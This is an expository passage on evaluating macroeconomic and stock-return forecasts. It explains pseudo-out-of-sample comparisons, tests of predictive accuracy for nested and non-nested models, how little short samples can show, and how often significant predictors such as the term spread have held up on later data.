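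The dispute is mostly about how to report research. Armstrong allows that a significance test may be useful within a forecasting procedure, such as when deciding whether to adjust for seasonality. Choosing regressors is a similar decision. But the conventional significance level may be a poor choice even there. Armstrong cites simulations by Goodwin and Lawton in which correcting every judgmental forecast for bias worked better than correcting only when the bias was statistically significant. One would expect this result if many of the biases were larger than their standard errors but too small to be significant.

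### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption behind the formula is that the coefficient will be the same in the forecast period as in the sample. If a structural break later reduces the coefficient to less than half its old value, including the regressor makes forecasts worse than leaving it out, however large the t-statistic was.

The conversion also assumes that the regressor was not selected by searching through several candidates. If it is the best of 20 useless regressors and has a t-statistic of 2.1, the estimated gain is still 4% of the error variance, but the estimated coefficient is entirely sampling error, and using it raises the MSFE by 4.41/60, or 7%.

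The standard error also has to be right. In the earlier example with autocorrelated errors, a printed t-statistic of 2.1 should have been about 1.4, at which the estimated gain is zero. For a single added regressor, the λ > 1 rule still holds with autocorrelated errors if the t-statistic uses a corrected standard error. Clark and McCracken have no formal result for several regressors and overlapping outcomes. In that case, their bootstrap test rejected equal accuracy in 16% to 18% of samples instead of the intended 10%, and much of the excess came from persistent regressors.

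Estimating k coefficients from T observations raises the MSFE by approximately σ²k/T when k is small. For 20 useless regressors and 60 quarters, this formula gives an increase of 33% of the error variance, but the actual increase is just over 50% if the regressors are normally distributed.

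## Running a forecast comparison and judging what it can show

A forecaster can choose an earlier date, make the forecasts that the equation would have produced from then on, and compare them with the outcomes, instead of calculating an expected gain from a t-statistic. Economists call this a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise because the forecaster already has the later data and only sets them aside. This check is useful, but 20 or 40 quarters of forecasts are rarely enough to show whether a predictor helps.

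### Steps in a forecast comparison

For the credit spread and 60 quarters of data, the steps are:

1. Choose the benchmark. To judge the credit spread alone, use the same equation without it. To judge the whole equation, an autoregression or the historical mean is more usual.
2. Choose the first forecast date. Starting after quarter 40 leaves 20 one-quarter forecasts.
3. Choose the estimation window. An expanding window uses all the data up to each forecast date, and a rolling window uses only the latest 40 quarters.
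4. Assemble the figures that were available at the forecast date. Choose the regressors and lags from those figures alone, estimate both equations and forecast the next quarter.
5. Move forward one quarter and repeat step 4 until the data run out.
6. Divide the equation's MSFE by the benchmark's, and test the difference.

A rolling window drops old data that may no longer be relevant, but its coefficients are less precise. Each estimated coefficient adds about 2.5% of the error variance to the MSFE with a rolling window of 40 quarters, and about 2.0% on average with an expanding window. For the five coefficients in the invented table, the difference is a little over 2%, so dropping the old data lowers the MSFE only if those data are fairly misleading.

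Choosing the regressors again at every date matters as much as re-estimating the coefficients. Suppose a researcher picks the credit spread because its t-statistic over all 60 quarters is 2.1, then estimates its coefficient on the first 30 quarters and forecasts the last 30. The researcher has already used the last 30 quarters to select the spread, so they are no longer a fair test. A useless spread would still beat the benchmark in about 74% of such samples, compared with about 35% of samples if the researcher had picked it without looking at the data.

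Revised data also let later information into the forecasts, because statistical offices keep revising GDP for years. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, note that most researchers ignore this problem, as they did themselves in some papers. A study that uses today's figures throughout tests only whether a predictor would have helped if those figures had existed at the time. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis keep the old versions of US data, called vintages. The forecaster also has to decide which version of the outcome to forecast, such as the first release or the latest revision. These problems affect past and future GDP growth but not the credit spread, because bond yields are not revised.

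### Three tests and their null hypotheses

The three-quarter example that introduced the MSFE had benchmark errors of 1, −3 and 2 and competing errors of 0, −3 and 1. Subtracting the competing squared errors from the benchmark squared errors gives 1, 0 and 3, which average 1.33. Three forecasts are far too few for any test.

The Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995, divides the average difference by its standard error, which here gives 1.33/0.88, or about 1.5. The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate on average. Diebold and Mariano took the forecasts as given, and Kenneth West extended the theory in 1996 to forecasts from estimated equations. In West's version, the null hypothesis is that the equations would be equally accurate on average with their population coefficients. Normal critical values then work for two least squares equations if neither contains the other,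 such as one with only the credit spread and one with only sentiment.

Clark and McCracken's out-of-sample tests are for nested models, where the benchmark is the larger equation with some coefficients set to zero. The null hypothesis is that those coefficients are zero in the population. Their MSE-F statistic divides the sum of the differences in squared errors by the larger model's MSFE, which gives 4/3.33 = 1.2 in the example. Their forecast-encompassing statistics multiply each benchmark error by the gap between the two forecasts. If the extra regressor contains useful information, the benchmark forecast tends to be too low when the larger model's forecast is higher, so the average product is positive.

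The Clark–West test has the same null hypothesis of zero coefficients. It adds the squared gap between the two forecasts to each squared-error difference, to compensate for the noise from estimating coefficients that are zero under the null. The gaps in the example are 1, 0 and 1, so the adjusted differences are 2, 0 and 4, and the t-statistic is 1.7. Each adjusted difference is twice the encompassing product, so the two t-tests are the same. The Clark–West test is attractive mainly because normal critical values are usually a reasonable approximation for forecasts one quarter ahead.

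| Test | Null hypothesis | Critical values |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano, with West's theory | Equal accuracy at the population coefficients | Normal, if the models are not nested |
| Clark–McCracken | The extra coefficients are zero | Special tables or a bootstrap |
| Clark–West | The extra coefficients are zero | Approximately normal, one-sided |

Neither test for nested models shows whether the larger equation forecasts better with its estimated coefficients. Suppose that over 80 quarters the benchmark's MSFE is 5.00, the larger model's is 5.05, and the squared gap between their forecasts averages 0.60. The relative MSFE is 1.01, so the predictor made the forecasts slightly worse. The Clark–West difference is 5.00 − (5.05 − 0.60) = 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.39. The t-statistic is therefore 1.4, which exceeds the one-sided 10% cut-off of 1.28. Both results can hold because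 the coefficient may well differ from zero but be too small for the predictor's contribution to outweigh the error from estimating it. A reader who finds "significant out-of-sample predictability" in an abstract therefore also needs the relative MSFE to judge whether the forecasts improved.

Giacomini and White proposed a test in 2006 that does concern the estimated equations. It uses the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic, but the forecaster has to estimate the equations on a rolling window that is short relative to the number of forecasts. Estimation error then doesn't vanish as the number of forecasts grows, and normal critical values are valid even for nested models. A sample of 60 quarters is barely long enough for a short window followed by many forecasts.

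### Why nested models need their own critical values

If the extra coefficient is zero, the two models would make identical forecasts with their population coefficients, and every squared-error difference would be exactly zero. The differences that a forecaster observes come only from estimating a useless coefficient. Suppose the forecaster estimates both models once, on R quarters, and then forecasts the next P. With one extra regressor and independent errors, the sum of the differences, divided by the error variance, is approximately

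2√(P/R)·z₁z₂ − (P/R)·z₂²

Here z₂ is the scaled error in the estimated coefficient, and z₁ measures the chance correlation between the regressor and growth in the forecast period. They are independent standard normal variables. The first term averages zero, and the second is always a loss. With equal halves (P = R), the sum averages −1 and is positive in only 35% of samples, which explains the earlier figure for a useless predictor. The 5% critical value of MSE-F is then about 1.7.

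Normal critical values don't account for this built-in loss, so a Diebold–Mariano test of nested models rejects the benchmark too rarely. Clark and McCracken ran simulations modelled on US inflation data, with forecasts four and eight quarters ahead and tests at the 10% level. With one of the more reliable standard errors, the test rejected a true null in 0.3% to 9.8% of samples.

Short comparisons at long horizons can reject a true null too often, because their standard errors are often too small. With 20 eight-quarter forecasts and three extra predictors, a Clark–West test with Newey–West standard errors rejected a true null in 27.7% of samples. A bootstrap that held the regressors fixed kept the rejection rate close to 10%, and never above 12%. If data revisions are predictable, the usual t-statistic for nested models grows without limit in either direction as the sample gets longer, even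 if the extra regressor is useless.

### How little 40 forecasts can establish

Suppose the errors of two forecasts are normally distributed and independent over time, each with a variance of about 1, and have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the difference between their squares is

Var(e₁² − e₂²) = 4(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.95, this variance is 0.39. The average difference over 40 forecasts then has a standard error of √(0.39/40) = 0.099, or about 10% of the MSFE. An observed gain of 5% is therefore about half a standard error, with a 95% interval from roughly −14% to +24%.

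The forecaster would need (1.96/0.05)² × 0.39, or about 600, forecasts for a true gain of 5% to produce an expected t-statistic of 1.96. That is 150 years of quarterly data, and even then the test would detect the gain only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,220 forecasts.

Detecting a nonzero coefficient takes much less data than measuring the gain from it. Suppose a predictor with a known coefficient lowers the MSFE by 5%. The errors of the models with and without it then have a correlation of 0.975. To reach an expected t-statistic of 1.96, a Diebold–Mariano test with normal critical values needs about 300 forecasts, a Clark–West test needs about 80, and an ordinary in-sample t-test needs only 73 quarters. Unlike the forecast tests, the in-sample test doesn't require earlier data for estimation.

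Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, used simulations to find how large an improvement has to be. Converted to relative MSFEs, the results show how low the ratio must fall to be significant in a one-sided 5% test:

| Forecasts | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.9, each with autocorrelation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
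| 20 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 160 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With 40 forecasts and a correlation of 0.9, the MSFE has to fall by about 21%. Few macroeconomic predictors are likely to reduce it that much. Ashley concludes that a forecaster who cannot set aside at least 40 to 80 observations should not expect a usable answer, and that even 100 are usually too few for gains below 20%. The simulations treat the forecasts as given, so they apply most directly to non-nested models.

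One of Ashley's examples compares three forecasts of the Dow Jones index over 96 quarters, from 1975 to 1998. A simple time-series model had an MSFE 8% below that of a constant-growth forecast, but the difference was not significant even at the 10% level. Its MSFE was 16% below that of a no-change forecast, with a Diebold–Mariano p-value of 0.06.

In another example, two models of the US wheat market differ only in which city's wheat price they use. Over 16 quarters, one had an MSFE 19% lower than the other when forecasting domestic consumption, and a bootstrap test gave a p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. The result was this clear in such a small sample because the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.99. But both models made a huge error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction in MSFE was 15% and the median p-value rose to 0.08. A single recession quarter can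 have the same effect on a comparison of growth forecasts, so it helps to plot the errors before running any test.

### The dispute over which evidence comes first

In a 1980 study, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee tested whether advertising Granger-causes consumer spending, meaning that past advertising helps to predict spending, given spending's own past. The usual test is an in-sample F-test on the predictor's lagged values. They considered this test risky and argued that "a sound and natural approach" must rely "primarily on the out-of-sample forecasting performance". Many economists have since discounted in-sample significance unless an out-of-sample test confirms it.

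Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, dispute this. They call a test unreliable if it rejects a true null more often than its stated level. By this definition, an in-sample test of a regressor chosen in advance is as reliable as an out-of-sample test if both use the right critical values.

Specification searches make in-sample tests unreliable, and Inoue and Kilian point out that they do the same to out-of-sample tests. After seeing how well each predictor forecasts, a researcher can try another before publishing. With 20 independent useless predictors tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore 64% out of sample, just as it is in sample.

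Because both kinds of test are equally reliable, the choice between them depends on power. Inoue and Kilian compared two in-sample tests, an F-test and a one-sided t-test, with four out-of-sample tests. The out-of-sample tests were an MSE-type test and an encompassing test, each with coefficients estimated once or updated every period. The single predictor had an autocorrelation of 0.9, its strength corresponded to true t-ratios from about 0.4 to 3.6, and the initial estimation sample covered 30% to 70% of the data. They simulated 20,000 draws from the large-sample distribution of each test and used the 10% level.

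The in-sample F-test had more power than all four out-of-sample tests at every predictor strength and every sample split. The one-sided t-test had an even larger advantage because it uses the sign that theory predicts, which the out-of-sample tests cannot do. Inoue and Kilian then added a second, useless candidate predictor and raised the critical values to allow for the search. The one-sided t-test still had more power than the out-of-sample tests in every case. The F-test still had more power than the tests that estimate the coefficients once, but its ranking against those that update them varied with the predictor's strength and the split.

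Inoue and Kilian's argument about reliability is convincing, and it removes the main reason for assuming that an out-of-sample test is more trustworthy. Their power results are narrower. They apply to large samples and a stable relation, as Inoue and Kilian acknowledge, and all the tests have the same null hypothesis, that the coefficient is zero. Splitting the sample to test that hypothesis wastes data. But Inoue and Kilian say they want to know whether a relation exists in the population. That is different from choosing the better forecasting model, and they note that a misspecified model may be preferable for forecasting.

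Clark and McCracken answer the criticism on similar grounds. They accept that in-sample tests often have more power to reject zero coefficients, but argue that someone who plans to forecast with a model can reasonably judge it by its past forecasts. A predictor whose true t-ratio is between 0 and 1 has a nonzero coefficient in the population, yet including it makes forecasts worse. They suggest testing for zero coefficients first, then testing for equal accuracy with estimated coefficients. The second test will seldom reject in a short sample, so this sequence mostly protects against adding regressors and is much less effective at finding useful ones.

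The two sides also interpret structural breaks differently. Suppose the credit spread predicted growth for the first 45 quarters and then stopped. In a long enough sample with such a break, an in-sample F-test will reject the null of no predictability. Inoue and Kilian count this as an advantage because the relation did exist, but it is a drawback for a forecaster. Clark and McCracken find that out-of-sample tests are effective at showing whether a predictor still works at the end of the sample, although the result depends heavily on when the break occurred and when the forecasts start.

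Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee's advice works best when the later data played no part in choosing the model. A 2004 simulation study by Clark found that searching for a model in one period and testing its forecasts in a later one gives tests with the right rejection rate. Like pre-specification, this separation is hard to achieve in macroeconomics because the researcher already knows what happened in the later period.

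### The choice of the first forecast date

Starting the forecasts later gives more precise coefficient estimates but leaves fewer forecasts to judge them by. To maximize power, Clark and McCracken tentatively suggest making at least as many forecasts as there are observations in the initial estimation sample, and perhaps many more. But the early forecasts then come from an equation much less precise than the one the forecaster would use today.

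With 60 quarters, an expanding window and 30 forecasts, estimating a coefficient adds an average of about 1.39/60 of the error variance to the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), compared with 1/60 when the equation is estimated on the whole sample. A predictor therefore needs a true full-sample t-ratio of about 1.18 to leave the MSFE unchanged in the exercise, but only 1.00 for forecasts made now. A predictor with a relative MSFE slightly above 1 may have become worth including now that the whole sample is available for estimation.

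The choice of split date can also reverse the conclusion. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, tested 21 predictors of US stock returns, using up to 85 years of monthly data. They calculated a Clark–West p-value for every possible split that left at least 5% of the data on each side. The results varied so much that a researcher could support or refute predictability just by moving the split date.

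They recommend plotting the p-values for all the splits, or testing the average or largest Clark–West statistic with bootstrap critical values that account for the search over dates. These tests broadly agreed with the in-sample t-tests, as one might expect, since both have a null hypothesis of zero coefficients. A joint test of all 21 predictors rejected the hypothesis that none of them has predictive power.

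There are also published tables of critical values for searches over splits, but tests that use them can reject too often when the predictor is persistent. In Kolev and Karapandza's simulations with 1,200 months and a predictor that behaved like the dividend–price ratio, tests based on one set of tables rejected a true null in 9.8% and 13.3% of samples instead of 5%. The bootstrap avoids this problem by reproducing the predictor's persistence and its correlation with returns. For a short quarterly sample, the plot is probably more useful than any of the tests. If a predictor beats the benchmark only when the forecasts start in one particular year, its success probably depends on a few quarters.

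### Many candidates and machine learning

A forecaster who compares many candidates with one benchmark has to account for the chance that the best one won by luck. White's reality check does this, but it rejects too rarely for nested models because it ignores the larger models' estimation error. Hubrich and West instead take the largest of the Clark–West t-statistics and simulate its critical value from a multivariate normal distribution. The one-sided 5% critical value is 1.64 for one candidate and 2.80 for 20 independent candidates. Correlated candidates need a smaller adjustment. Clark and McCracken report that Hubrich and West's method works reasonably well with 17 models for forecasts one quarter ahead, but not for four quarters ahead in small samples.

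Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2023), in *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates*, also compare each one-predictor model with the benchmark, using a new statistic designed for nested models, and combine the results into a single test. The null hypothesis is that no candidate has predictive power, and the alternative is that at least one does. A rejection is therefore a reason to keep looking for a good predictor, but it doesn't establish that the best-looking candidate has predictive power.

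Machine-learning forecasts raise a further difficulty because methods such as the lasso may estimate hundreds of coefficients. Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, derive conditions under which the usual standard errors for forecast accuracy remain valid. The forecaster should normally use the same measure of error for estimation and evaluation, such as squared error. The estimates must also approach the best coefficients quickly as the sample grows, which generally requires that only a few predictors matter and that they are not too collinear with the others.

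In their simulations, the lasso had as many candidate predictors as there were observations. Each 95% interval was meant to contain the MSFE that the best coefficients would give. It actually did so in these shares of samples:

| Predictors | Total observations | Equal halves | One forecast per four estimation observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, five matter | 1,000 | 76% | 94% |
| Uncorrelated, five matter | 6,000 | 90% | 95% |
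| Correlations of about 0.99, fifteen matter | 1,000 | 47% | 82% |
| Correlations of about 0.99, fifteen matter | 6,000 | 0.4% | 17% |

With collinear predictors, a larger sample made the intervals worse, because they narrowed while the lasso's estimation error did not shrink fast enough to keep them centred in the right place. Escanciano and Parra therefore recommend making few forecasts relative to the size of the estimation sample, which is the opposite of the advice for maximizing power in ordinary regressions. In a sample of 60 quarters, one forecast for every four estimation observations gives 12 forecasts. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the gain is about 18 percentage points.

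## How often significant predictors have held up on later data

A single forecast comparison is usually too imprecise to establish whether a predictor improves forecasts, but hundreds of comparisons together show how often similar predictors have continued to do so. For growth and inflation, statistically significant predictors have been about as likely as others to forecast well in both halves of a long test period.

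### Seven countries and two periods

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, collected quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 for the G7 countries, with up to 43 series per country. Most were asset prices, such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. They added one predictor at a time to an autoregression for inflation or output growth and made pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts with an expanding window. They then compared these forecasts with those of the autoregression alone, separately for 1971–84 and 1985–99.

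They also ran a Granger causality test on each predictor over the full sample. The test was significant at the 5% level for 40% of the inflation predictors and 44% of the output predictors. But only 9% of the inflation predictors and 12% of the output predictors beat the autoregression in both periods when forecasting two quarters ahead.

Beating a benchmark in two periods is hard, so a fairer test is whether success in the first made success in the second more likely. In Stock and Watson's figures for forecasts two quarters ahead, about 29% of the inflation predictors that beat the autoregression in 1971–84 also beat it in 1985–99, compared with about 30% of those that had not beaten it in the first period. For output, the shares were about 43% and 38%.

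The results for asset prices alone were similar. At four quarters ahead there were 211 combinations of asset price, country and outcome measure for inflation, and another 211 for output:

| Beat the autoregression in | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods | 6% | 10% |
| 1971–84 only | 18% | 21% |
| 1985–99 only | 29% | 16% |
| Neither period | 46% | 53% |

If success in one period were independent of success in the other, about 9% of the inflation forecasts and 8% of the output forecasts would have succeeded in both. Predictors with a significant Granger test were no more likely than the rest to succeed in both periods.

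The term spread is the best-known predictor that failed on later data. When used to forecast US GDP growth four quarters ahead, its MSFE was 0.48 times the benchmark's in 1971–84 and 2.51 times the benchmark's in 1985–99. In Germany the ratio rose from 0.51 to 1.09.

### Sampling error is not enough

Some of these reversals must be luck, since in each period about a third of all predictors beat the autoregression, roughly as often as a useless predictor would. But useless predictors rarely produce large gains. Stock and Watson calculated that a relative MSFE below about 0.92 to 0.96 would be significant at the 5% level, and most of the improvements they found passed that test.

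They then simulated data in which predictors differ in strength but their relation to the outcome never changes. For each of 788 combinations of predictor, country and outcome, they estimated a small model of the two series on the full sample. In each of 5,000 draws from these models, they generated artificial data of the same length and recorded how far the relative MSFE moved between the two periods. The middle half of the simulated changes spanned 0.12, compared with 0.34 in the actual data. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was 0.27 in the simulations and 1.00 in the actual data.

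A weakness of this simulation is its constant error variance. In the United States the typical error of the benchmark GDP forecast fell from 3.19 to 1.31 percentage points between the two periods, so its MSFE fell by 83%. A coefficient error of a given size therefore adds about six times as much to a model's MSFE relative to the benchmark's in the second period. This fall in volatility probably explains some of the extra movement in the data.

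Stock and Watson also tested the coefficients directly for a structural break, a change over time in the true relation. Their test, the Quandt likelihood ratio (QLR), splits the sample at each date in turn except those near the ends, tests whether the coefficients differ before and after, and keeps the largest test statistic. Because the test searches over dates, its critical value is higher than usual (about 8.7 for a single coefficient, instead of 3.84). The test rejected stability for 78% of the asset-price equations for inflation and 71% of those for output.

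A significant Granger test did not indicate that a predictor's relation with inflation was stable. Across all the inflation predictors, 40% had a significant Granger test and 77% failed the stability test. If the two results were unrelated, 31% of the predictors would have had a significant Granger test and also failed the stability test. The actual share was 32%.

Horváth, Rice and Zhao (2025) explain in *Detecting Multiple Change Points in Linear Models with Heteroscedastic Errors* that common break tests reject stability too often when the variance of the errors changes, which is a problem in this period. They derived a corrected test and applied it to models of US GDP growth, industrial production, employment, inflation and share returns. The 78% may be too high, but they still found breaks with the corrected test, so instability does not look like a by-product of the tests.

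### A relation that ends partway through the sample

A relation that has already ended can still be significant in the full sample, because the full-sample coefficient is roughly an average over the whole period. Suppose a predictor would have a true t-ratio of 4 in 60 quarters if nothing changed, but its coefficient drops to zero after quarter 36. The full-sample estimate then averages 60% of the old coefficient, and the t-statistic averages about 2.3. The predictor is significant at the 5% level in nearly two-thirds of samples, and the gain estimated by the formula (t² − 2)/T averages about 7% of the error variance. But forecasts from quarter 61 onwards use, on average, 60% of the old coefficient when the true value is zero, which raises the MSFE by about 11%.

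Clark and McCracken (2002), in *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, measured this effect in simulations with 200 observations. When the relation ended halfway, the full-sample F-test still rejected the hypothesis of no relation in 95.7% of samples, while an out-of-sample test on the last 33 observations rejected it in 11.6%. The same out-of-sample test rejected it in 91.9% of samples when the relation lasted throughout, so low power, the usual weakness of such tests, does not explain the difference.

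The forecast test also did better when a relation was new. If the relation began at observation 150, the forecast test rejected in 71% of samples and the F-test in 48%. But an out-of-sample test can also reject after a relation has ended. When the forecasts covered the last 133 observations and the relation ended at observation 150, the forecast test still rejected in 86% of samples, although the predictor had been useless for the last 50 observations.

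They then looked at two US relations, using quarterly data from 1954 to 2000 and forecasts one quarter ahead. Both predictors were highly significant in the full sample, with F-statistics of 16.5 for the term spread and 30.2 for share prices. Break tests dated a change in both coefficients to the first half of 1984:

| Predictor and outcome | Coefficient before the break | Coefficient after | Relative MSFE, 1971–85 | Relative MSFE, 1986–2000 |
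|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spread, GDP growth | 2.04 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| Share price growth, industrial production growth | 0.149 | 0.039 | 0.84 | 1.53 |

The full-sample coefficient on the term spread was 1.08, which fits neither period. A wrong coefficient increases the expected squared forecast error in proportion to the square of the coefficient's error. If the true value is 0.35, using 2.04 adds about 24 times as much squared forecast error as leaving the spread out, and using 1.08 adds more than four times as much.

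Share prices still contained some information about industrial production after 1984, and a forecast-encompassing test for 1986–2000 was significant. But forecasts that used share prices were much worse than the autoregression's, because the estimated coefficient on share prices was far too large.

To check that a break could produce this pattern, Clark and McCracken simulated the term-spread equation with and without one. With constant coefficients, an out-of-sample test rejected about equally often in the two forecast periods, in 74.5% and 79.7% of samples. With the 1984 break, it rejected in 96.4% of samples for 1971–85 and 1.1% for 1986–2000, much like the actual results. Letting only the error variance change gave results like those without a break, which goes some way to answering the doubt about Stock and Watson's simulation. (The break date came from the same data, so a model with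 the break was bound to fit better to some extent.)

Such breaks have plausible economic causes. A tightening of monetary policy raises short rates relative to long ones and slows the economy later, so the term spread's usefulness depends on how the central bank behaves. Stock and Watson also note that a central bank that keeps inflation on target can make a good predictor of inflation useless, since any remaining deviations are surprises.

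Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, stresses that breaks in coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for forecast performance to change over time. In a long sample, for instance, a test may detect a small shift in a coefficient that hardly affects the forecasts. A predictor with a stable coefficient can also stop improving forecasts because it barely moves, as happened with short-term interest rates when they were stuck near zero. Rossi therefore recommends tracking forecast performance over time instead of testing the coefficients for breaks.

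### Predictors of stock returns

Financial economists have the longest record of re-testing published predictors. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal and Welch, 2004 working paper, published 2008) re-tested variables that earlier papers had found to be significant predictors of the equity premium, the return on US shares minus the return on Treasury bills. These included dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. The paper forecast the premium at each date using only data from before that date. Of 51 annual regressions, 46 had a larger root MSFE than forecasts using the historical mean.

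Goyal and Welch had expected roughly a tie, because many of the forecasts covered the same years in which earlier researchers had discovered the predictors. One well-known predictor, a ratio of consumption to wealth and income, had an additional advantage because its usual version relies on coefficients estimated from the full sample, which no investor could have known at the time. They therefore built a second version using only data available at each date.

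*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) repeated the exercise for 29 variables from 26 later papers, with data to the end of 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even in-sample, although the samples included the original periods. Half of the rest forecast poorly. That leaves about ten of the 29 at most, and the paper describes only a small number as performing reasonably well both in-sample and in forecasting.

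An earlier version, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, has data to 2020 and gives results variable by variable. The out-of-sample R² below is one minus the relative MSFE, so a positive number is an improvement on the historical mean:

| Predictor | t-statistic | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | Out-of-sample R² |
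|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment relative to capital (quarterly) | −3.42 | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.3% |
| Company accruals (annual) | 2.98 | 4.70 | 7.16 | 16.7% |
| Cyclical consumption (quarterly) | −3.57 | −1.84 | −1.57 | −1.2% |
| Consumption–wealth ratio (quarterly) | 0.51 | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.6% |
| Short interest (monthly) | −1.28 | 0.06 | −0.39 | 0.7% |

The full list has 54 regressions, some of which repeat a variable with different timing. Nine have a t-statistic above 1.96 in absolute value, and five of those beat the historical mean out of sample, compared with 11 of the other 45. Significance therefore looks more informative here than it did in Stock and Watson's data. But the t-statistics come from the full sample, including the years being forecast, so forecasters could not have known them at the time.

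Predictors of GDP growth probably hold up better on later data than predictors of returns have. Investors who learn that a variable predicts returns can trade on it, which moves prices and weakens the relation. Trading can't weaken a link between credit spreads and GDP in this way, although a central bank may weaken it by responding to the spread. Returns are also mostly unpredictable, so even a good predictor reduces the MSFE only slightly, and estimation error can easily outweigh the gain.

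### Estimation error, search or a break

A significant predictor can forecast badly because its coefficient is imprecise, because researchers found it by trying many regressions, or because its relation to the outcome changed. These causes produce different evidence, though they often overlap.

Estimation error alone has a limited effect on forecast accuracy. Adding four lags of a useless predictor to an equation estimated on 60 to 100 quarters raises the MSFE by roughly 4% to 7% of the error variance. That is far too little to explain a relative MSFE of 2.51, but it could explain many of the ratios between 1.00 and 1.10 in Stock and Watson's tables. Estimation error is also probably why forecasts of returns based on cyclical consumption were slightly worse than the historical mean, even though its coefficient was similar in both halves of the sample and its t-statistic was −3.57. The early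 forecasts relied on short samples, and a forecaster with all the data might do better.

A better explanation for why many return predictors lost their significance is that researchers tried many variables and published the significant ones. Suppose a variable has a t-statistic of 2.5 in 40 years of data. Adding ten years in which it has no relation to returns would lower the t-statistic only to about 2.2 on average. If a third of the variables fell below the cut-off, many of them probably started only just above it, as one would expect from such a search.

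The US term spread looks more like a real relation that changed. Its full-sample t-statistic was 3.8 with a robust standard error, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for about 250 candidates. The spread also predicted well in Germany in the first period. The timing leaves some doubt, because most of the papers that popularized the spread appeared between 1988 and 1991, shortly after the estimated break. A predictor found by searching data up to the mid-1980s would also have started to fail at about that time. A break still seems more likely, given how strong the earlier relation was.

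The consumption–wealth ratio is harder to classify. Its coefficient changed sign between the two halves of the sample, which could be due to a structural break or to a chance relation in the first half. More data on the same series would not show which, because the relation would be absent from now on under either explanation.

### Evidence since the pandemic

Recent studies show the same reversals, but they mostly test whole forecasting methods, so they are only indirect evidence about single predictors. *LGB+* (2026) compares machine-learning forecasts with an autoregression. For US unemployment one quarter ahead, its reported errors for a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, correspond to a relative MSFE of 0.74 from 2007 to 2019 and 2.04 from 2022 to early 2025. The change is large, but the later period covers only thirteen quarters.

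The relative accuracy of inflation forecasts has also changed over time. The method in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026), which uses data on individual prices, was less accurate than a model based on past inflation at every horizon before 2020. Afterwards it was more accurate at 23 of 24 horizons, and its average absolute error was about 40% lower at the longest ones. The simpler model began to do better again at the end of the sample, as inflation subsided. Neither model predicted the surge of 2021–22.

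Bargman, Medda and Sedai Sharma (2026), in *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, tested the Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment or other measures of economic slack. They forecast US core inflation with 3,968 randomly generated combinations of predictors, using data from 1983 to early 2025. These forecasts were slightly more accurate than forecasts based on inflation's own past.

Estimation error was part of the problem. A conventional equation with three predictors and eight lags of each has 25 coefficients. Bargman and colleagues first merge the predictors into one index, which cuts the number to 12. This version reliably beat the conventional one at forecasting six to eight quarters ahead.

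Data revisions can also make a predictor's record look better than it was. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) measures how much each variable contributes to a random forest's out-of-sample forecasts of US inflation. Inflation in the consumer spending index had an importance of 0.78 on revised data, the highest reported, but only 0.04 on the figures available at the time.

The term spread has also given a false warning of recession. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell below the three-month yield in October 2022, which many analysts treated as a nearly infallible sign that a recession was coming. The Capital Spectator's *The Yield Curve's "Infallible" Recession Signal Failed This Time* pointed out that the expansion had continued two years later. The bank BMO calculated that the 2022 inversions had implied a recession by the second quarter of 2024 at the latest. An inversion in late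 1966 was not followed by a recession either.

A single false alarm is weak evidence against a signal that was never certain. If a yield curve inversion were followed by a recession 85% of the time, there would be a 62% chance of at least one false alarm in six inversions. The false alarm mainly shows that the earlier record contained few recessions.

A Federal Reserve note (2022) had already argued that forecasters were watching the wrong spread and favoured a near-term forward spread, which reflects how markets expect the policy rate to move over the next year and a half. With that spread in the equation, the gap between ten-year and two-year yields added no predictive power for recessions or for GDP growth over the next four quarters. The result is a reason not to interpret any one spread's coefficient on its own, but it does not show that the near-term spread will keep predicting for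 longer than earlier spreads did.

### Predictors that survived

Measures of economic activity have the best record among Stock and Watson's predictors of inflation. For US consumer prices four quarters ahead, capacity utilization had a relative MSFE of 0.74 in 1971–84 and 0.80 in 1985–99, and the unemployment rate had a relative MSFE of 0.76 and 0.89 in the same periods. These large gains lasted nearly three decades but did not extend to every country. In Japan, the relative MSFEs for unemployment were 1.19 and 2.32.

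Even the American result depends on the benchmark. In 1985–99, a forecast that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year had a relative MSFE of 0.79, slightly better than capacity utilization's. This forecast used no predictor or estimated coefficients. Its relative MSFE in 1971–84 was 1.19, so forecasters could not have known beforehand that it would be the harder benchmark to beat.

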